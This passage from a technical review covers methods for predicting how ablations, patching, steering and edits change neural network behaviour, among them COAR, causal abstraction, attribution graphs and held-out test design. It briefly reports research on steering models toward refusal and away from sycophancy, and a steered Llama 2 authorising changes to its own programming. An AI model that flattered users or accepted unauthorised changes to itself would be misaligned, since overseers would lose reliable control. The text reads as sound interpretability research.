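Removing a larger share of components at random improves the forecast for the pair but worsens it for single components, which fits what Shah and colleagues found when they varied the share. The example also shows that a good average score can hide a large error. At p = 5%, only one random trial in 400 removes both A and B, so the forecast misses nine tenths of the pair's effect but still has a correlation of 0.92 with the true drops.

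One remedy is to add a term for the pair, equal to the joint effect minus the two separate effects (here 2 − 0 − 0 = 2). This is easy with three components, but 22,720 filters form 258 million pairs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the simplification as a tradeoff of COAR's linear form. Shah and colleagues suggest decision trees or kernel methods as alternatives but leave trying them to later work.

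Language models contain such backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study the circuit GPT-2 uses to name the recipient in sentences such as one where John gives Mary a drink. Three attention heads help produce the right name, which normally scores 2.57 logits higher than the wrong one. Removing all three changes that margin by only 0.28 because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

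The researchers prove that, in the intact network, a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, its derivative and the effect of removing it. They therefore measure each head's effect with and without the three main heads in place, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. In the three-component example, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 2, while C's stays at 1.

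This ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact network. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

The method needs few measurements when only one set of heads is removed. With 141 candidate heads, it takes two shared measurements and two per candidate, or 284 in total. Replacing the exact measurements with derivatives, again taken with and without the main heads, gave almost the same score (0.938 against 0.941). Most of the benefit therefore comes from a single well-chosen trial, the removal of the three main heads. However, the method requires knowing in advance which components to remove.

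### Choosing edits with the fitted coefficients

Shah and colleagues also used COAR to choose edits. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they compared each filter's coefficients on ten images of fences with its coefficients on 50 other images, then removed the eight filters that mattered most to the fences specifically. Removing them cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy. In another network, adding a blue square to an image could change the answer to "airplane". Removing 25 of that network's filters raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%.

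This is a harder test than predicting the effect of random sets, because eight filters picked for their extreme coefficients are very different from 1,136 picked at random, and the edit also had to work on images not used in the regression. Side effects were not always negligible. An edit to a hair-colour classifier raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47% to 85%, but lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5%. The researchers chose how many filters to remove by checking results on a validation set, so they didn't rely on the forecast alone.

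Shah and colleagues see these edits as evidence that locating a behaviour can help with editing it, which Hase and colleagues' results on factual knowledge had called into doubt. The two findings are compatible. COAR removes components in both its trials and its edits, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing, which restores activations, could guide edits with ROME, which rewrites weights. Prediction is much easier when the trials and the planned intervention are the same operation.

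Some evidence suggests that predictors transfer between closely related operations. On CIFAR-10, Shah and colleagues fitted coefficients to trials that halved the components' activations, and these coefficients also predicted the effect of setting components to zero. But halving and zeroing change a component in the same direction, so this is little evidence that predictors would transfer to steering, which can push an activation in any direction.

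Later work has applied the same approach to text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) intervenes on the earlier steps of a model's written reasoning, records the log-probabilities of later steps, and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each earlier step affected those log-probabilities.

### Language models trained to report the outcome

COAR needs a new set of trials for every input. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead train one predictor on trials from many prompts. Their predictor is a language model, which they call the explainer, and the model it describes is the target.

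The trials are activation patches on factual prompts. The researchers give the target a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of allowed answers. They then run the prompt again, replacing the activations at one token in one block of eight or nine layers with activations from a second prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of". To keep the explainer's input small, they average the second prompt's activations over the block and insert the average at each of its layers.

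The explainer receives the text, the layers, the token and the inserted vector, which takes the place of a word in its input. It must predict whether the intervention would change the most likely output, and name the output either way. The questions describe adding a feature or steering toward it, but the trials replace activations, so the scores are evidence about patching, not steering.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in percent. The middle score is the macro-F1 for whether the output changes:

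| Target | Explainer | Whole answer correct | Changed or not | Named output correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen | Qwen, without the inserted vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen | Llama | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama | Llama | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama | Llama, without the inserted vector | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama | Qwen | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |

Each model predicted its own outcomes better than the other model did. The models needed training to do this, since untrained they got the whole answer right only 3% to 5% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to describe itself. The explainer does differ slightly from the target, because training changes only the explainer.

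That explanation is less convincing for patching. In the rows without the inserted vector, Qwen scored only 4 points lower than when it saw the vector, and it still beat Llama, which did see it. Much of Qwen's advantage must come from something else. One plausible source is that a copy of the target can easily work out what the target would answer without the patch, which is the correct prediction whenever the patch changes nothing.

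Removing the layer or the token hardly affected the scores. The explainers may still have used them, since Llama could learn to recover the layer and the token from the text and the vector with 98.7% accuracy.

A closely related model may also do as well as the model itself. In a separate task, describing what activates a feature of Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B. The two models have very similar activations. Li and colleagues' patching tests don't include such a similar pair, so it is unclear whether a closely related model would share the model's advantage in those tests.

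A more basic problem is that a predictor could score well just by learning where changes happen, because most patches leave the answer alone and patches at certain tokens and layers nearly always change it. Li and colleagues filtered the trials to prevent this. The test cases for Llama are balanced overall, with changes in 51% of them, but not within particular kinds of patch. Patching the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changed the answer in 449 of 478 cases. Patching the second prompt's answer, where it appears in the list of options, changed it in all 489 cases.

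A small lookup table would predict whether a patch changes Llama's answer better than the trained explainer, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table has 20 entries, one for each combination of token kind and block of layers, and each entry gives the outcome that was more common in training. Based on the paper's counts, the table would be right for 82% of the test cases and have a macro-F1 of about 82%, compared with 77.5% for the explainer. The counts cover five kinds of token, which make up nearly all of the test set, judging by the reported standard errors. The explainer also predicts the new output, which the table can't do.

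*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An encoder reduces each activation to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and a decoder answers from those concepts alone. The training data are web text and questions about what the model assumes about a user, and include no intervention outcomes. In the test closest to an intervention, the system has to use the altered activations to identify concepts that the researchers had implanted in the model, which is the reverse of predicting an intervention's effects.

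### What the trials cost

A trained predictor saves work only if it replaces more runs than it took to train. Testing one new set of filters on one image takes one run, while fitting COAR for that image on ResNet-50 takes 100,000. Fitting COAR is worthwhile when there are a huge number of combinations to search. For example, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose eight filters out of 22,720, but once the coefficients are known, sorting them is enough to find the most promising eight.

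The number of runs grows with the number of inputs, because each input has its own regression. At 100,000 runs per image, the 60 images used for the chain-link fence edit require six million runs. The GPT-2 test covered 1,000 stories with 200,000 trials each, or 200 million runs. The practical way to limit the number of runs is to average coefficients over a few typical inputs, as the edits do.

The explainers can predict the effects of patches on new prompts without new trials. The training set for Llama's explainer contains about 13,500 patches, selected from a larger search over all tokens and blocks of layers. For a single question, however, using an explainer takes at least as much compute as running the patch, which gives the true answer. The explainer needs the activation from the second prompt, just as the patch does, and then has to process the first prompt plus a question about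 it. Li and colleagues recommend checking explainers' reports against real interventions when the stakes are high.

Additive forecasts seem to save more testing for combinations of steering vectors. Once a developer has tested each vector separately, they can add the measured effects to forecast what every pair will do. Testing all the pairs in a list of 67 vectors would take millions of texts. But the effects may not add up, and two vectors that are harmless separately may produce broken text when combined. A developer could test 100 randomly chosen pairs to see how often the sums are wrong, although, as with A and B, a random sample can easily miss the few pairs that interact strongly.

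## Causal models of a network and the predictions they support

COAR estimates its coefficients from trials that remove components, so we have little reason to trust their predictions about other operations, such as adding a steering vector. A causal model can cover both operations because it specifies which variables carry an effect from the input to the output and how the network computes each one.

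### From a fitted formula to a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use a deterministic form of the structural causal model, in which a function computes each variable from the others. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it does so in two steps:

S = a + b

answer = S + c

A regression on the network's inputs and outputs would find that the answer is a + b + c. This predicts what happens when an input changes, but it doesn't contain S. The two-step model also predicts what happens when we intervene on S. Geiger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention, shown here for the input (1, 2, 3):

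| Intervention | New rule for S | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | a + b | 6 |
| Hard: fix the variable at a constant | 10 | 13 |
| Soft: replace its function | a − b | 2 |
| Interventional: transform its existing function | (a + b) + 2 | 8 |

Activation patching is a hard intervention, whereas steering and ROME edits transform existing functions. All the forecasts in the table follow from two equations, so making them doesn't require testing each kind of intervention first.

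The forecasts depend on the equations being right, and ordinary inputs and outputs can't confirm that they are, as the example of networks A, B and C showed. The network's weights form an exact causal model, but using it means running the network, so a forecaster needs a much smaller model that still predicts the effects of interventions correctly.

### Interchange interventions

A small causal model is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on its variables gives the same results as making the corresponding changes in the network. The usual test is an interchange intervention. For the addition model, it has three steps:

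1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activation that supposedly holds S. In the small model, S is 9.
2. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and replace the same activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the network's answer with the small model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

This is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output. The network would still output 6 if the activation had no effect on the answer, and 15 if the activation held the complete sum.

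An answer of 12 would rule out both of those possibilities, but it wouldn't confirm that the activation holds a + b. Each number in the source input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base input, so replacing any two of them raises the sum by 6. A less regular source input separates the hypotheses:

| Source input | If the activation holds a + b | If it holds b + c | If it holds a + c |
|---|---|---|---|
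| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (2, 4, 7) | 9 | 12 | 11 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true over many pairs of inputs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the abstraction exact at 100% and approximate below that. In practice, a score of 100% covers only the pairs tested, and 100 successes on 100 random pairs are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3% across all pairs.

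The score also depends on how often the small model predicts a change. If it predicts no change for half of the pairs, an activation that has no effect will score 50%, provided the network does the task correctly. Accuracy on the pairs where the answer should change is therefore worth reporting separately.

A correct causal model of one task doesn't predict most side effects. The addition model has no variable for tone or willingness to refuse, so it can't predict whether changing S also changes either.

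### Variables spread over many neurons

The network may not hold S in a single neuron, so distributed alignment search (from Geiger and others) looks for S in combinations of neurons. It trains an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation without stretching it, so that swapping a few of the new coordinates gives the answers the small model predicts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits later work on this method with making interchange interventions practical in large language models.

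Suppose the base activation is (1, 2), the source activation is (4, 3), and the trained matrix places S along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 for the base and 4.8 for the source. The interchange raises the base coordinate by 2.6 and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

(1, 2) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.56, 4.08)

This has the same form as steering, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2.6, so we can use the causal model to predict what steering will do at other strengths. In the addition example, the interchange raises S from 3 to 9. If the coordinate increases evenly with S, steering at α = 1.3 should raise S to 6 and the answer to 9.

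### A flexible map can align almost anything

The orthogonal matrix is one example of an alignment map, which translates between activations and the variables of the small model. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

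- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

A flexible map can work like a lookup table. For the addition task, it could assign the activation for (1, 2, 3) to coordinates that include S = 3 and c = 3, and the activation for (4, 5, 6) to coordinates that include S = 9 and c = 6. After the interchange, the coordinates include S = 9 and c = 3. The map can convert these coordinates back into any activation that makes the network answer 12, even if the network never computes a + b.

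Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of inputs both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. In a small network trained on this task, linear maps became much less accurate at the third layer for two of the algorithms tested, as in earlier work. Nonlinear maps were almost perfect at every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights.

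They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was again to name the recipient in a sentence about giving. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. Pythia-410M starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy before training and at every stage of it.

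One algorithm for the equality task, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every map tested. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to align it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it by training.

A high score may reflect what the map has learned instead of how the network works. If so, the causal model may predict interchanges made through that map, but we would have no reason to trust its predictions for ordinary steering or weight edits, which don't use the map.

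### Restricting the map and changing the test

A common reply is to allow only linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of a linear map roughly followed the model's ability and came close to perfect only after full training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks can do so. However, Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are nonlinear.

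The restriction suits steering forecasts particularly well because a steering vector is a single direction. If we can find a variable only with a complex map, we can't expect to control the variable by adding αv.

The objection can also apply to linear maps. Their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Patching some directions can also give misleading results, so separate controls are needed.

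The other reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from its training data. The nonlinear maps did well on ordinary held-out sentences, so a random split into training and test data doesn't expose the problem. But accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from training, as it would be for a map that works like a lookup table for particular names.

A researcher can test a map further with interventions it was not trained on. After training it on complete interchanges of S, the researcher could steer halfway along the same direction, as in the forecast at α = 1.3, or change S and c together. The small model predicts a specific result in each case. A map trained to reproduce one kind of interchange would not be expected to produce those results unless it has found something the network uses.

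A causal model can pass these tests without being the only one that does. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the settings used to find the circuit for the naming task in GPT-2 small, including the type of intervention and the method of removing minor connections, and found many different circuits. A developer who relies on one of them should check whether the others give the same forecast.

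### Attribution graphs

In causal abstraction, a person has to propose an algorithm first. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead build a causal graph for one prompt from features found by training. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method begins with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLPs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' output instead of its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features. With this transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded cases where the original gave one token a very high probability.

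To study one prompt, the researchers add whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt. The result has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt, and the direct effects between features are linear. An attribution graph shows these effects as edges:

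edge from feature A to feature B = (activation of A) × (change in B's input per unit of A)

Suppose A has an activation of 2. Each unit of A adds 1.5 to B's input, and other sources add 1 in total, so B's activation is 3 + 1 = 4. Each unit of B adds 0.5 to a token's score, and each unit of A adds 0.2 directly, so the score is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If we remove A, the graph predicts that B will fall to 1 and the score to 0.5.

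Features also have thresholds. If B's threshold is zero, setting A to −2 gives B an input of −2 and switches it off. The score is then −0.4, whereas a purely linear forecast would give −1.4.

Ameisen and colleagues rank features by an influence score. They divide the size of each edge by the total size of all the edges into the same feature, multiply these shares along each path, and add up the products. A provides 75% of B's input, B provides 83% of the token's score, and A provides the other 17% directly. A's influence on the token is 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.83 = 0.79, which matches the 79% fall in the score when we remove A. The influence score ignores signs, so it can predict how strongly one feature affects another, but not in which direction.

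### Checking the graph in the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore suppress groups of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt 36 + 59 has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing features on the last-digit path should therefore change the last digit but not the approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change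 but was less reliable for the exact digit.

These case studies are fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually set features to the negative of their original value, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. They also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

A broader test used 20 prompts and removed every feature in each graph, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured size of the effect. Some of this agreement is probably built in, because freezing attention almost guarantees that the direct edges are right. If feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's score, suppressing A lowers B nearly automatically, so only the effects on C and the token really test the graph.

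The researchers also applied the same perturbation to the replacement model and the original and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Tests with other layers and kinds of perturbation gave cosines between 0.6 and 0.8. If the error is measured relative to the squared length of the original model's change, the lowest possible error at a cosine of 0.8 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the 0.4 comes from errors in the direction of the predicted change.

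The errors grew over later layers. The predicted directions became less accurate gradually, but the predicted sizes could become very wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, which is plausible because normalisation limits the effect of large changes, and a model with fixed divisors lacks that limit.

Freezing attention matters even more for steering. During these tests, the researchers froze the attention weights in the original model too, whereas an ordinary steering vector can change which tokens the model attends to. The reported agreement therefore doesn't cover that part of the vector's effect. In some prompts, most of the interesting computation happens in attention. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks for the year the Second World War ended, the graph can trace the answer "B" to a feature for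 the correct option, but it can't show how the model recognised that option.

A graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, even though an intervention may activate them. When a request for malicious code was written in scrambled spelling, error terms replaced almost all the features on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the model to refuse. This seriously limits the use of graphs for predicting side effects on safety.

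Building the transcoder also takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. Once the transcoder is trained, its builders and other researchers can use it to produce graphs for any number of prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

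### Choosing where to steer

A causal model can also help with the simpler decision of which parts of the network to steer. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) look for attention heads that act as causal mediators, carrying the effect of a change in the prompt to the answer.

For example, they ask a model to explain time in prose and, separately, in verse. They then rerun the prose prompt with one head's output patched in from the verse prompt. The head's score is

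log(probability of the verse answer) − log(probability of the prose answer)

and they steer the heads with the highest scores. Because the method scores whole answers, it doesn't require a behaviour to show up in one particular token.

The researchers compared this with four other ways of choosing heads. Attribution patching estimates the same scores from derivatives. Knockouts set each head's output to zero instead of patching it. A third, non-causal method ranks heads by how accurately a probe can read the behaviour from them, and the fourth picks heads at random. The tests covered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three goals: inducing refusals, reducing sycophancy, and switching from prose to verse. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

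The table shows the success rates of three kinds of steering, averaged over the models and goals. Mean steering replaces a head's output with a scaled average, and ReFT trains a small adjustment to the output.

| How the heads were chosen | Difference of means | Mean steering | ReFT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
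| Probe accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

These figures average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including many poor ones, so they measure how wide a range of settings works, not how well the best setting works. With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time for all but one pairing of model and goal.

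Patching's advantage over probes comes mainly from difference-of-means steering; with mean steering, the two did almost equally well. Knockouts are also a causal method, but across all three kinds of steering they did no better than random choice, so choosing heads by intervention isn't enough by itself. Patching probably succeeds because it closely resembles the steering that follows, since both move a head's output toward its value on the contrasting prompt. This similarity may also explain why these results are more encouraging than Hase and colleagues' findings on causal tracing.

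The choice of heads doesn't always matter. For some models and goals, steering all the heads at once worked as well as steering selected heads. On one model, steering a random 3% of the heads could make every test answer in the sycophancy task more critical than the unsteered answer.

The researchers used the same 50 pairs of prompts to choose the heads, build the vectors and test them. When they tried their best choices on other datasets, success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The original sycophancy prompts differed only in whether the user loved or hated a piece of writing, while the new ones asked the model to respond to experts' opinions. The chosen heads may have carried the user's like or dislike of the writing rather than a general tendency to agree.

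## Designing held-out tests

A held-out test can reveal only failures that occur under the conditions it includes. The attention heads that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues studied controlled sycophancy poorly on other datasets, and testing more prompts of the original kind would not have revealed this. Test designers therefore have to decide how the test should differ from the original data.

### What is new in the test

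| What is new | What the test leaves out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Some questions, for every intervention | The forecast holds for other questions of that kind |
| Steering strengths | Some values of α | The forecast holds at strengths nobody has run |
| Steered behaviour | All effects of one steering vector | The forecast works for a new vector |
| Measured behaviour | All changes in one behaviour | The forecast works for a behaviour nobody has scored |
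| Edits | All edits of some subjects or relations | The forecast works for edits unlike those on record |
| Layers | All interventions at some layers | The forecast can help choose a layer |
| Models | All data from one model | The forecast works without trial interventions on the model |

Success in one row says little about the others. SteerBoost, for example, did worse on unseen concepts than on new prompts for known ones.

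New prompts can differ from the original ones in format or in the collection of text they come from, and either difference can change the result. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward accepting changes to its own programming. The model authorised a change when they offered "yes" and "no" as answer options, but when they asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change without proper authorisation. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) repeated some of its interventions on a second collection of text and found that one pattern was specific to the Wikipedia text used at first.

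Held-out tests should also cover a range of steering strengths. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compared the effect of steering in ordinary chat with its effect when the model works as an agent that calls tools. Earlier work had treated the ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect as a fixed property of each model. In all five combinations of model and steering goal that Pinto could score, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. A forecast checked at only one strength could have looked right or wrong depending on the strength chosen.

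Claims about new models are the hardest to support because most studies include so few models. Ong and colleagues measured thousands of effects, but on only three models. They used two of the models to form a rule for predicting the layers where their propagation forecast would most outperform a direct comparison of vector and probe. The rule worked on Gemma-3-4B, but the pattern on Qwen2.5-7B was the reverse of what it predicted.

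### How random splits leak information

The obvious way to test a forecast of side effects is to hide a random tenth of the measured effects and predict them from the rest. This makes the task much easier than forecasting a new intervention. Suppose three steering vectors change four behaviours by these amounts:

| Steering vector | Initiative | Examples | Formality | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
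| P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Column average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

Suppose we hide one entry at a time and predict it as the average of the other two in its column. No prediction is off by more than 0.15, and together the predictions explain 95% of the variance, even though the method uses no information about the vector. It ranks the vectors in reverse order within every column, because the higher the hidden value, the lower the average of the other two. For initiative, it predicts 0.75 for P, 0.85 for Q and 0.80 for R.

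Hiding a whole column exposes the problem, because the prediction for initiative then comes from the average of the nine remaining entries, −0.07, which is about 0.87 too low. Hiding a whole row changes nothing, since the predictions never used the row. The column averages do predict a new vector's effects here, but only because all three vectors have similar effects. A more elaborate forecast that also explained 95% would not have been evidence that we understood the individual vector.

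If a random tenth of the effects in a matrix of 52 vectors and 67 behaviours are hidden, each hidden effect still has about 46 visible effects in its column (the same behaviour) and 59 in its row (the same vector). A flexible predictor can use those effects to learn which behaviours are sensitive and which vectors are disruptive. When a behaviour appears both as a row and as a column, a strict test has to leave out both. Ong and colleagues did this for cosine similarity, fitting each prediction only to pairs that didn't involve the held-out behaviour.

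Near-duplicates leak information too. If the predictor has had access to an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's city, an edit that changes its country does not test a new subject, and steering vectors for "friendly" and "warm" target nearly the same behaviour. Grouping related cases and holding out whole groups prevents this leak. Error bars should use the same grouping. Sixty-seven effects of one vector are not independent trials, so Ong and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their sign forecasts by resampling whole vectors.

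Researchers can also leak information from the test set through their own choices, so they have to choose the layer or penalty using separate data. Even then, how they choose limits what they can claim. Shih and colleagues used calibration data to select each task, layer and strength where steering worked well. Their experiment can therefore show how steering works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

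### Baselines a forecast has to beat

Always predicting "no detectable change" is a surprisingly strong forecast. Between half and two thirds of the side effects that Ong and colleagues tested were not statistically significant, so this forecast would be right at least half the time. Pres and colleagues found that a sycophancy vector changed their likelihood scores for true and false statements by at most 0.01, so a more sophisticated forecast could improve very little on predicting no change.

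When predicting signs, the baseline is to always predict the more common sign. Pinto compared several predictors of how the required strength shifts between chat and agent use on four models. The shift was negative on all four, so always predicting "negative" scores 100%, and sign accuracy can't distinguish a good predictor from this baseline.

For sizes and rankings, the baseline is the average effect of other interventions on the same behaviour, as in the small matrix. To test whether a forecast adds anything to this baseline, one can subtract the average from each measured effect and score the forecast on what remains. When Ong and colleagues did this, the rank correlation of their propagation forecast fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 on Gemma-3-4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 on Qwen, so most of what the forecast got right was specific to the particular vector.

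If records of earlier interventions exist, the forecast should also beat a baseline that copies the outcome of the nearest one. It did not in Ong and colleagues' tests on new vectors. Another baseline, which needs no access to the model, compares the written definitions of the behaviours. It gave rank correlations of only 0.07 to 0.10 in the same study, so the forecasts did not merely reflect similarities between definitions.

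A predictor that works for one purpose can be worse than a trivial baseline for another. Pinto used Billa's logit-lens accuracy to predict the shift between chat and agent use, but the squared error was over 300 times that of predicting the average shift. Billa never proposed the measure for this purpose, so the result doesn't contradict his findings.

The choice of score can hide all such differences. Ong and colleagues also scored predictions by naming the two behaviours most likely to change and counting how many did. Random guessing scored 42% to 53%, and methods that reused earlier measurements scored 82% to 92% by naming behaviours that change under nearly every vector.

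### The noise ceiling

Measured effects depend on the sampled prompts, the random draws during generation and the judge. Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would not match them exactly. If the noise is unrelated to the true effects and to the forecast, the attenuation formula gives

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of forecast × reliability of outcome)

A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences. The correlation between two independent repeats estimates this share. Suppose repeated measurements of the effects correlate at 0.64 and the forecast has no noise. A perfect forecast would then correlate with the measured effects at √0.64 = 0.8. A forecast that correlates with them at 0.4 has an estimated correlation of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 with the true effects.

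Researchers often split one set of prompts in two instead of repeating the whole measurement. Each half is noisier than the full set, so the correlation r between the halves understates the reliability. Ong and colleagues correct for this with

ceiling = √(2r / (1 + r))

If the 0.64 came from two halves, the ceiling would be 0.88 instead of 0.8. Both formulas are exact for ordinary correlations but approximate for rank correlations.

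The ceiling also depends on the quantity being predicted. On Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues estimated each side effect separately for six kinds of prompt. The halves correlated at 0.66, which implies a ceiling of 0.89. When they subtracted each side effect's average, leaving only the differences between kinds of prompt, the correlation dropped to 0.28. That implies a ceiling of 0.66, so even a perfect forecast of how a side effect varies with the kind of prompt would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.66.

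Errors that recur in every measurement don't lower the ceiling. If a judge model wrongly gives longer text higher scores for depth, it will do so in both halves, and the formula will count the resulting differences in score as real. The ceiling then applies to predicting the judge's scores, which is not quite the same as predicting the behaviour.

### The spread of the test cases

A correlation also depends on how much the outcomes vary across the test cases. Suppose each forecast is a fixed multiple of the outcome plus an error whose typical size doesn't depend on the outcome. A correlation of 0.50 then means that 25% of the variance in the forecasts comes from the outcomes and 75% from error, a ratio of 1 to 3. If the outcomes in another set of test cases have twice the standard deviation, the variance from the outcomes is four times as large and the error variance is unchanged. The ratio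 becomes 4 to 3, and the correlation rises to √(4/7), or about 0.76.

In general, if the standard deviation of the outcomes grows by a factor u, a correlation r becomes

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Halving the spread turns 0.50 into 0.28.

The forecast is equally accurate in all these cases, so a high correlation from a wide range of outcomes is not evidence of a mistake. A wide range, as in the test of CLaRE, is a sensible way to find out whether a measure works at all, but the correlation will usually be lower among ten similar edits. Testing a random sample of the interventions that developers would consider avoids the need for a correction whose assumptions may not hold. When a study reports results for a subset, it helps to define the subset before seeing the outcomes, as Ong and colleagues did by taking their safety-related behaviours from the original list.

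Combining measurements in different units can also create a relationship. Pinto estimated the shift between chat and agent use in two ways. Over seven cases, the gap between the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.89 with another property of the steering curves. But a unit of steering strength means something different on each model, and when Pinto expressed the gap as a fraction of the estimate, the correlation fell to 0.32.

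### Ranking, sign, size and calibration

A forecast can be perfect by one standard and useless by another:

| Measured behaviour | Forecast change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.00 | +0.40 |
| Hedging | +1.00 | +0.20 |
| Humour | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Formality | −0.50 | −0.10 |

The forecast ranks the changes perfectly and gets every sign right, but each predicted change is five times the actual one. Its average error is 0.75, compared with 0.19 for a forecast of no change. A developer who accepts changes of up to 0.5 would reject this vector because of the predicted changes in warmth and hedging, although the actual changes in both are well within the limit.

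Forecasts of size are calibrated if the measured changes average 0.4 across all cases with a forecast of 0.4, and likewise for other values. Multiplying the forecasts in the table by 0.2 would calibrate them. The factor has to be estimated from other interventions with measured effects, and testing whether it still holds requires a further set of interventions.

Probabilities can be calibrated as well. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten vectors a 90% chance of working, and seven work. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

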